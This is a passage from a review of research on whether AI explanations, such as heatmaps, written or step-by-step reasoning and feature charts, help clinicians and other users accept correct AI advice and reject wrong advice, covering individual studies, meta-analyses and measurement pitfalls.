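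Medical knowledge alone may not have been enough here. A clinician knows that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia, but also needs to know that a highlight outside the lungs means the model relied on something there. In the maze experiments, people learned during practice that a line through a wall meant a wrong answer.

### Heatmaps, text or both

*Fool Me Once* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) compared heatmaps with written explanations. Its 85 participants, who ranged from medical students to trainee radiologists, each examined 80 chest X-rays. For each X-ray, an AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and was right 70% of the time. Participants saw only the suggestion for a quarter of the X-rays, and also saw a heatmap, a written explanation or both for the rest. The written explanations came from a model trained on real radiology reports. The best-performing fifth of participants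 earned double pay.

Three experienced radiologists rated how factually correct each explanation was, regardless of whether the AI's suggestion was right. An AI that wrongly suggests pneumonia may still correctly describe something on the X-ray that would matter for diagnosing it. Kayser and colleagues split the explanations at the median into more correct and less correct ones.

Accuracy across all the X-rays did not differ significantly between the four conditions, but differences appeared when the researchers analyzed correct and incorrect suggestions separately.

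| AI's suggestion | Explanation | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Any | Accuracy with text was 7.3 points lower than with both, and 6.2 lower than with a heatmap |
| Wrong | More correct | People with text were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than people with no explanation |
| Right | Less correct | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with a heatmap, and 5.7 higher than with both |
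| Right, or wrong | More correct if right, less correct if wrong | Accuracy with both was 6.3 points higher than with no explanation |
| Right, or wrong | Less correct if right, more correct if wrong | Heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points |

Text explanations made people agree with the AI more often overall (67.3%, versus an average of 63.8% in the other conditions). This helped when the AI was right and did harm when it was wrong, much like the narratives in Marusich and colleagues' experiment. Adding a heatmap to the text removed much of this harm, perhaps because people could compare the words with a place on the image.

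Accurate explanations were harmful when the AI's suggestion was wrong, and poor ones could help. In one case the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, and people who saw its poor explanations did better than people who saw only the suggestion. A difference in quality between the explanations for right and wrong answers helps the reader, so making explanations more accurate will not be enough if those for wrong answers improve too.

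The experimenters could not assign explanation quality at random. X-rays with a good explanation for a wrong answer may look more like the suggested disease, and the X-rays in each quality group sometimes differed between types of explanation. Some of the differences were no longer significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of text and heatmap together, when the explanation's quality matched the AI's correctness, remained significant.

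Participants preferred the text, even though it led to the most overreliance. On average they ranked the heatmaps last, below having no explanation. They thought the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

### Step-by-step explanations for radiologists

The participants above were still training or had not specialised in radiology. By contrast, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, recruited 101 US radiologists who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and a CT or MRI scan. One group worked alone. The others saw output from the language model GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or one diagnosis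 with step-by-step reasoning.

| | Diagnosis only | List of five | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's (first) diagnosis correct | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists' accuracy, compared with working alone | +5.0 points | +2.5 points | +12.2 points |
| Wrong diagnosis accepted when the explanation was also wrong | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists scored highest when GPT-4 gave step-by-step reasoning, 7.2 points higher than when it gave only the diagnosis. But GPT-4 also got one more of the 20 cases right when it wrote out its reasoning, which could account for up to five of those points. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning and 89.6% with only the diagnosis, a difference that was not significant. In another analysis, which adjusted statistically for GPT-4's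 correctness, radiologists still did better with the reasoning.

In the study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists accepted about as many wrong diagnoses when they saw the model's reasoning as when they didn't. This doesn't support the paper's claim that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors. If the reasoning helped, it more likely did so by persuading radiologists to accept correct diagnoses.

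Doctors use lists of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early, yet radiologists who saw GPT-4's list of five usually accepted the first entry even when it was wrong. However, the first entry was wrong in more cases than the single diagnoses were, and radiologists may have been prone to make the same mistake in some of those extra cases.

### Helping professionals accept correct advice

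Professionals also reject good advice. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier experiments in which experienced clinicians often dismissed an AI's recommendations, good or bad, while novices relied too much on bad ones. An explanation that has no effect on overreliance could still be useful if it reduces underreliance.

The most direct evidence comes from Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. They gave 222 physicians correct advice on chest X-rays, so anyone who made a wrong diagnosis had failed to benefit from it. Annotations on some of the X-rays showed where the problem was visible, and these raised accuracy by 5.7 points among doctors in internal and emergency medicine (*p* = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (*p* = 0.120).

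The two groups' gains differ by only about two points, and the statistical model includes no test of whether annotations helped one group more than the other. The results therefore don't establish that only the first group benefited, although the paper's title suggests it. On the hardest X-ray, annotations seemed to help radiologists a good deal too, so a doctor's need for help with a particular case may matter more than their specialty.

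Gaube and colleagues also told participants that some of the advice came from an AI and some from a human radiologist. In their statistical model, an annotation multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.3 when the advice was attributed to a human. When it was attributed to an AI, the factor works out from the paper's figures to only about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57). This difference could be due to chance, but it makes the benefit of annotating an AI's advice less certain than the overall result suggests.

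A doctor can easily check an annotation on an X-ray by looking at the marked spot, but heatmaps are usually vaguer. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They scored 82.5% alone, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap, so nearly all of the gain came from the prediction.

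Many medical studies can't separate the effect of an AI's explanations from the effect of its predictions. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool* (2026), 20 doctors predicted whether patients' lung cancer would stay stable or improve. Their accuracy rose from 57% to 65% when they saw an AI's predictions together with Shapley explanations. The study didn't test predictions without explanations, so the predictions alone may account for the whole improvement.

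Explanations can also make knowledgeable people trust an AI less. In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who decided, with an AI's help, which internet domains to block as malicious. Those who saw explanations trusted the AI less afterwards but did not perform better, so there is no sign that their lower trust helped them reject wrong recommendations. Participants applied their own criteria, and Roch and colleagues suggest that seeing where the AI drew its boundaries may have created doubt.

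### Radiologists at work

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied doctors using AI on their own patients, where the consequences are real. Over ten months, they observed 40 radiologists in three departments of a US teaching hospital and recorded more than 1,000 diagnoses, some made with AI and some without. When using AI, the radiologists made their own judgement before opening its result, as in a two-step workflow. None of the AI tools explained its results.

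| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the AI showed | Circles on a CT scan | Marks on a mammogram | An age in years and months |
| How radiologists could check it | Scroll through the layers of the scan, change the contrast, compare older scans | Look again at the mammogram, with under three minutes per patient on average | Look again at one X-ray and a textbook |
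| What they usually did | Investigated the result and often revised their judgement | Dismissed it after a brief look | Kept their own judgement |

In all three departments, the AI disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers saw. Only the lung specialists regularly used these disagreements. One of them examined three spots the AI had circled, rejected one and added the other two to the diagnosis. The breast specialists, who often saw more than 100 patients a day, had spent years looking at marks that turned out to be harmless. "It's not worth my time to evaluate it," one said.

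This fits the cost-benefit account well. It also shows that people can check an AI's answer without an explanation if the case itself contains enough evidence. A circle on a lung scan shows a radiologist where to look, and they can then examine that spot from many angles. Breast specialists also got marks, but they found it harder to decide whether an abnormality was cancer than to find it, and a mark doesn't help with that decision.

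Nobody knows how much of this was underreliance, because the researchers had no long-term health outcomes to show who was right. In one case, a radiologist asked for more images of a spot that the AI had not marked, and a colleague who saw the new images judged the spot harmless. The AI may have been right, and paying attention to it might have saved the patient a second visit.

The disagreements over bone age may have mattered less, because a difference of a few months need not change the diagnosis. Radiologists at the hospital disagreed with the tool's exact ages, such as 11 years and 8 months, which were more precise than the one-year steps in their textbook. In published tests, the tool had matched specialists more than 95% of the time on whether a child's development was normal.

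An explanation might have helped here, since the radiologists kept wondering which bones the tool had used. The underlying algorithm could produce heatmaps, but the hospital's version didn't show them. Lebovitz and colleagues think explanations would make it easier to engage with an AI's result but wouldn't guarantee that people do, because reading explanations takes time too.

The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations* describes security analysts who now review fewer cases, each with dense supporting information that can be hard to verify. The study behind it, Singh and Mulgund's *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, also found that analysts' decisions to overrule the AI depended partly on whether they could defend those decisions under scrutiny. Analysts who expect to answer for a decision have more reason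 than most crowd workers to check the AI, but they also have a reason to choose whatever is easiest to justify.

### Accepting part of a recommendation

Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses because often nobody knows the right answer. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to choose treatments for four past patients with sepsis while thinking aloud on a video call. An AI recommended doses of fluids and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what most clinicians had done.

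Clinicians saw no AI for the first patient, a bare recommendation for the second, a chart of the most important features for the third, and a ranking of five treatments for the fourth. They rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the feature chart than with the bare recommendation, and said it increased their confidence more. Yet they chose the recommended treatment about 42% of the time with every version of the AI, compared with 33% when they had not seen the recommendation.

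The study had 24 decisions in each version, so it could have missed a moderate effect on acceptance. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the AI. But the gap between ratings and behaviour resembles the one Nagendran and colleagues found between what doctors looked at and what they called useful.

The recordings show why a simple count of acceptances can mislead. Seven clinicians ignored the AI throughout, three either followed it fully or overruled it, and two always accepted at least part of its advice. The other twelve negotiated, and in 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI they agreed with it about fluids or vasopressors but not both. Some accepted the treatment but changed the dose, or waited to see how the patient responded. An experiment with only two options would have to count each of these responses as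 accepting or rejecting the advice.

Some clinicians had good reasons to reject the AI's advice. It sometimes recommended 75 millilitres of fluid over four hours, which one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Other reasons are harder to judge. Eight clinicians expected the AI to follow the treatment guidelines, which call for fluids before vasopressors, and some dismissed advice to start vasopressors early. There is some evidence that early vasopressors help, so the AI may have been right. An AI can't improve doctors' usual practice if they accept only advice that matches it.

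The feature chart was poorly suited to changing their minds. The AI sorted patients into 750 groups and chose a treatment for each group, but the chart explained only why a patient belonged to a group. One clinician asked why a low level of urea nitrogen in the blood should lead to fluids instead of vasopressors, found no answer in the chart, and reasonably rejected the advice.

### Simulated cases and live patients

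All the experiments above that compared explanations with a bare answer used past or invented cases. Lebovitz and colleagues observed the care of real patients, but the tools gave no explanations. So none of these studies measured whether adding explanations to a working system changes how many of its errors reach patients. The medical imaging evidence is also uneven in quality, and the 2026 review rated only eight studies (15.7%) as at low risk of bias. Gaube and colleagues counted more than 190 AI products for radiology on the European market in 2023 and noted that few studies had tested their effects in ordinary clinical use.

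Doctors at work have other ways to catch a mistake. Eleven of the 24 intensive-care clinicians said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs or using ultrasound to see whether fluids would help. Simulations don't allow this, so clinicians may seem more dependent on the AI in them than they would be on a ward.

Other differences point the opposite way. Kayser and colleagues asked participants to judge one suggested finding per X-ray and rate how useful each explanation was, which encouraged them to read the explanations. A radiologist with a full list of patients has to look for every possible finding and may not open the explanation. Professionals also use the same tool for years, long enough to learn its typical errors or, like the breast specialists, to stop looking at its results.

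The bone-age tool would be good for testing explanations in live work. A hospital could show the tool's heatmaps for a random half of the X-rays and later ask independent specialists to assess the children's bone age. It could then see whether radiologists accepted more of the tool's correct results with heatmaps, and whether they also accepted more of its mistakes.

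## Pooled results, and how the choice of measure changes them

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, which helps when single experiments are too small to settle a question. To compare results from different tasks, researchers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. In experiments on AI advice, the standard deviation is often around 10 percentage points, so a standardised difference of 0.1 means roughly one percentage point of accuracy.

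### Explanations compared with the answer alone

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled 11 comparisons between people who saw an AI's answer with an explanation and people who saw only the answer, and found no clear difference in accuracy. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 68 such comparisons, with 7,706 participants, and found a small benefit.

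| Explanation compared with answer only | Standardised difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, all 11 comparisons | 0.07 | −0.15 to 0.30 |
| Haag, all 68 comparisons | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Haag, without studies at high risk of bias | 0.07 | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Haag, only studies at low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Haag, feature-based explanations | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
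| Haag, example-based explanations | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Haag, counterfactual explanations | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

Haag rated a study as riskier if, for example, the experimenters didn't say how they assigned people to groups. The riskiest studies showed the largest benefit (0.28), so the true average is probably below 0.09. The three types of explanation did not differ significantly from one another.

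The two meta-analyses also use different definitions of an explanation. Schemmer and colleagues included confidence scores, while Haag treated them as part of the ordinary AI advice. One of the two confidence-score comparisons in Schemmer and colleagues' analysis had more weight than any other result. Haag's search covered only the three types in the table, so the estimate provides little evidence about the narrative explanations that language models now write.

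Even a real gain of 0.09 would not show that people had become better at judging the AI. If the AI is right 80% of the time and the standard deviation is 10 points, people could gain as much by accepting 1.5 percentage points more of its right answers and 1.5 points more of its wrong ones, which would leave the discrimination gap unchanged.

### Effects in opposite directions

An average near zero may mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help on some tasks and hurt on others. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) tested the same kind of explanation on two tasks. The explanation was a rule listing the facts that were enough to determine the AI's answer, whatever the other facts were. The accuracy figures below come from the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which lists 50 people in each group.

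| Task | Answer only | Answer and rule | Standardised difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will a defendant reoffend within two years? | 63.9% | 60.0% | −0.55 (−0.95 to −0.15) |
| Does a person have a high income? | 70.0% | 73.0% | 0.28 (−0.11 to 0.68) |

The two effects average about −0.14, which describes neither task. The gain on the income task could be due to chance, but the two effects differ by more than chance usually produces. Across all 11 comparisons, Schemmer and colleagues estimate that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74. A designer who adds an explanation based on the average across those comparisons could therefore make decisions noticeably worse.

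Haag's larger collection suggests that such reversals are less common. Without the five most unusual comparisons, the average was almost the same (0.10), but the share of the variation due to real differences between studies fell from 50% to 15%. Most of the experiments are therefore compatible with the same small benefit, and a few differ sharply.

Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single task. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment with beer reviews, explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Neither meta-analysis pooled these two kinds of case separately, so neither could have shown this pattern.

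### People and AI together

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. People with an AI did better than people alone (effect size 0.64, interval 0.53 to 0.74) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference, and the researchers suggest that their field should give them less attention.

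That advice goes further than the evidence. Vaccaro and colleagues compared experiments that used explanations with experiments that didn't, and these also differed in their tasks, participants and AI systems. The comparison can't show what happens when a designer adds an explanation to a particular system. Haag's comparison is better evidence here because it is between groups within the same experiment.

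Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. When people were more accurate, people and the AI together did better than either alone (0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, they did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In an example from Vaccaro and colleagues, one research team used the same screens and an equally accurate AI for several tasks.

| | People alone | AI alone | Together |
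|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These results suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. This fits Chen and colleagues' proof that people need some knowledge of the task to tell whether an answer is wrong.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, object that most of these experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They found that only 10 of the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis included groups who learned the correct answer after each case. When people saw explanations without this feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31, from −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better on average (0.30, from −0.18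 to 0.48), although this interval includes zero.

Feedback may plausibly help people use explanations. In the maze experiments, people saw a line through a wall as a clear warning partly because they had practised with feedback. But only 24 effect sizes came from experiments that combined explanations with feedback, and no study assigned feedback at random, so the experiments that gave it may have differed in other ways. In the beer review experiment, people received feedback and did better with the AI than either did alone. Feedback may have helped them, but explanations gave no measurable improvement over a confidence score.

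### What each measure counts

Researchers can reach different conclusions about the same explanation because they use different measures. Of the 22 studies reviewed by Raees and Papangelis, 16 reported accuracy and 13 overreliance, but only 8 reported underreliance. At least five therefore measured overreliance but not underreliance, and in those studies a design that makes people reject advice whether it is right or wrong looks like a success. Eight studies reported the agreement rate, which is the share of final answers that match the AI's. Eight reported the switching rate, which is the share of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice.

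An invented example shows how these measures can conflict. An AI advises on 100 cases with two options each and is right in 80 of them. People answer each case before seeing the AI's advice. Their first answers are right in 56 of the 80 cases where the AI is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong, so they differ from the AI's in 38 cases. People never change a first answer that matches the AI's.

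| Invented numbers | Answer only | Explanation that helps people judge | Explanation that mostly persuades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches to a right answer, of 24 | 12 | 16 | 18 |
| Switches to a wrong answer, of 14 | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Agreement rate | 81% | 81% | 90% |
| Switching rate | 19% | 19% | 28% |
| Correct final decisions | 75% | 83% | 78% |
| Overreliance | 65% | 45% | 80% |
| Discrimination gap | 20 points | 45 points | 12.5 points |

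An experimenter who recorded only agreement or switching would conclude that the helpful explanation did nothing and that the persuasive one worked. Accuracy improves with both explanations, though more with the helpful one. Only overreliance and the discrimination gap show that the persuasive explanation did harm.

The 2023 measure by Schemmer and colleagues, which about half of the 22 studies used, counts only the 38 cases where the person and the AI disagreed. A person who decided all 38 correctly would get a perfect score and still accept the 6 wrong AI answers that matched their own.

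### Ratings and substitute tasks

Testing explanations on real decisions takes time, so researchers sometimes use quicker substitutes, such as asking people how much they trust or like an explanation, or having them predict the AI's answer from it. Buçinca and colleagues found in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020) that neither substitute predicted how well people did when they made the decision themselves.

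In that study, people judged from a photograph whether a meal's fat content was above a threshold. According to Schemmer and colleagues, people were better at spotting the AI's errors when they saw similar examples, but they preferred and trusted rule-based explanations. A designer who chose by ratings would have picked the less useful explanation. Prediction tasks have the same problem. In the apartment experiments, the people who could best predict the formula's estimates were worse at correcting its large error.

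Case-by-case trust ratings seem closer to measuring calibration. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 15 images of skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each image came with an AI's score for how likely the lesion was to be melanoma, a score for how reliable that prediction was, and a heatmap. Participants rated each prediction's trustworthiness and accuracy, and their own trust in it, from 0 to 100. The three ratings were strongly correlated (0.87 to 0.93), so participants may not have distinguished between them.

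The experimenters varied how they introduced the AI. Showing examples of confident or unconfident predictions made little difference. One introduction also warned that rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the AI's answer. Compared with an introduction without examples, this warning affected how closely people's trust ratings matched the AI's performance on three of six performance measures. Ventura and colleagues treat this as partial support for telling people about an AI's limitations.

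They also report that the set of 15 images a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust matched performance, compared with about 3% for the introductions. They infer that people noticed how well the AI was doing, but this doesn't follow. Calibration here means the distance between a rating and the AI's performance, and on most of the measures that performance differed from set to set. If everyone rated every prediction 70, they would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI was 70% accurate and 20 points off on a set where it was 90% accurate. The sets would then explain all the variation even if nobody had noticed how well the AI was doing. In the raw trust ratings, which avoid this problem, the sets explained only 6.4% of the variation.

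Calibration did not clearly improve over the 15 cases either, but participants never found out which predictions were right, so they had little to learn from. Because everyone saw the same kind of explanation, the experiment also can't show whether explanations help or harm calibration.

### Error rates, group sizes and reading

Experimenters usually make the AI wrong far more often than a good real system is. It was wrong half the time in Kim and colleagues' experiment and a quarter of the time in Buçinca and colleagues' 2021 study. The bone-age tool, by contrast, matched specialists more than 95% of the time in published tests. Frequent errors are useful in experiments because an AI that is wrong 5% of the time makes only one mistake in 20 cases, which is too few to measure a participant's overreliance.

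But which design looks better can depend on how often the AI's advice is wrong. The table shows how often people would find the right ingredient to replace at different error rates, assuming that at every rate they respond to right and wrong advice as they did in the 2021 study.

| Share of wrong advice | Ordinary explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 68.8% | 65.0% |
| 25% (as in the study) | 56.0% | 57.0% |
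| 50% | 40.0% | 47.0% |

Forcing improves accuracy only if more than about 21% of the advice is wrong. Below that level, it could still be worthwhile where missing an error does much more harm than rejecting a right answer. People may also behave differently when errors are rare, since checking then finds a mistake less often, so even this calculation relies on the optimistic assumption that laboratory results carry over to real work.

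Small groups are a separate problem. An experiment with 50 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.56 standard deviations, about six times Haag's pooled estimate of 0.09. Detecting a difference as small as Haag's with the same probability would take about 1,900 people per group. The non-significant results in two studies therefore don't rule out an effect. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the nine participants who saw coloured bars scored 4.5 points lower than the nine who saw only the AI's answer, but the interval runs from a very large harm to a moderate benefit (−1.43 to 0.45 standard deviations). In Cohen and colleagues' visual puzzles, a 21-point difference in error recovery also lacked clear statistical support.

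Large benefits found in small groups deserve the same caution. The biggest gain in the meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, 1.36 standard deviations, came from 15 people who saw example-based explanations while choosing insulin doses. The original experimenters had reported no significant difference.

Benefits are also harder to detect when some people don't read the explanation. If only 30% read it, and it raises their accuracy by 10 points, the group's average rises by three points. Detecting that smaller effect takes about 11 times as many participants as if everyone had read it. Unless the study measures reading, researchers can't distinguish this result from one where everyone read the explanation but few found it useful. Yet Raees and Papangelis observe that even studies designed to increase engagement barely measure it.

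### The case against explanations, and a reply

Some critics think explanations would fail even in better experiments. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, by a large group of researchers from universities and technology companies, argues that it is hard to explain a complex model after the fact in a way that is both accurate and understandable. An explanation that captures what the model computed is too complicated for most people to follow, while a simpler one leaves things out or gets them wrong, and the reader can't tell where. Simplified explanations also tend to be least accurate for borderline cases, where people most need help. Someone who judges an answer by its explanation therefore has to worry about errors in the explanation as well as in the answer.

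The critics want experts to test a system's predictions and certify it, much as regulators approve medicines. Doctors have used paracetamol safely for decades because trials show that it works, although nobody fully understands how. The critics think people should likewise trust a certified AI because tests show that it works, without needing an explanation of how.

The paper supports this with user studies, but one is weaker evidence than it appears. In that study, by Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians became less accurate when they were shown a biased AI's predictions with heatmaps. Accuracy fell slightly further when the predictions came without heatmaps, so there is no sign that the heatmaps caused the harm.

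A doctor can learn from certification that a tool is right 95% of the time, which helps set the overall level of trust, but not whether the tool is wrong about a particular patient. The doctor needs other help to judge individual cases.

Explanations may have helped in some experiments because readers could check them against the case in front of them. People rejected wrong answers when they could follow a line through a maze, and they caught more errors on law school questions when a language model compared each option with the argument. The dilemma about simplifying a model doesn't apply to explanations like these, because a route that reaches the exit is right however the AI found it.

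The critics could accept these results and call them verification, which they favour. Their paper uses "explanation" mainly for accounts of how a model works, so part of the dispute is about what the word means. The disagreement is more substantial for bars and heatmaps, which describe the model, and there the critics have the better case so far. Haag's estimate for feature-based explanations amounts to about one percentage point of accuracy, which people could have gained just by agreeing with the AI slightly more often.
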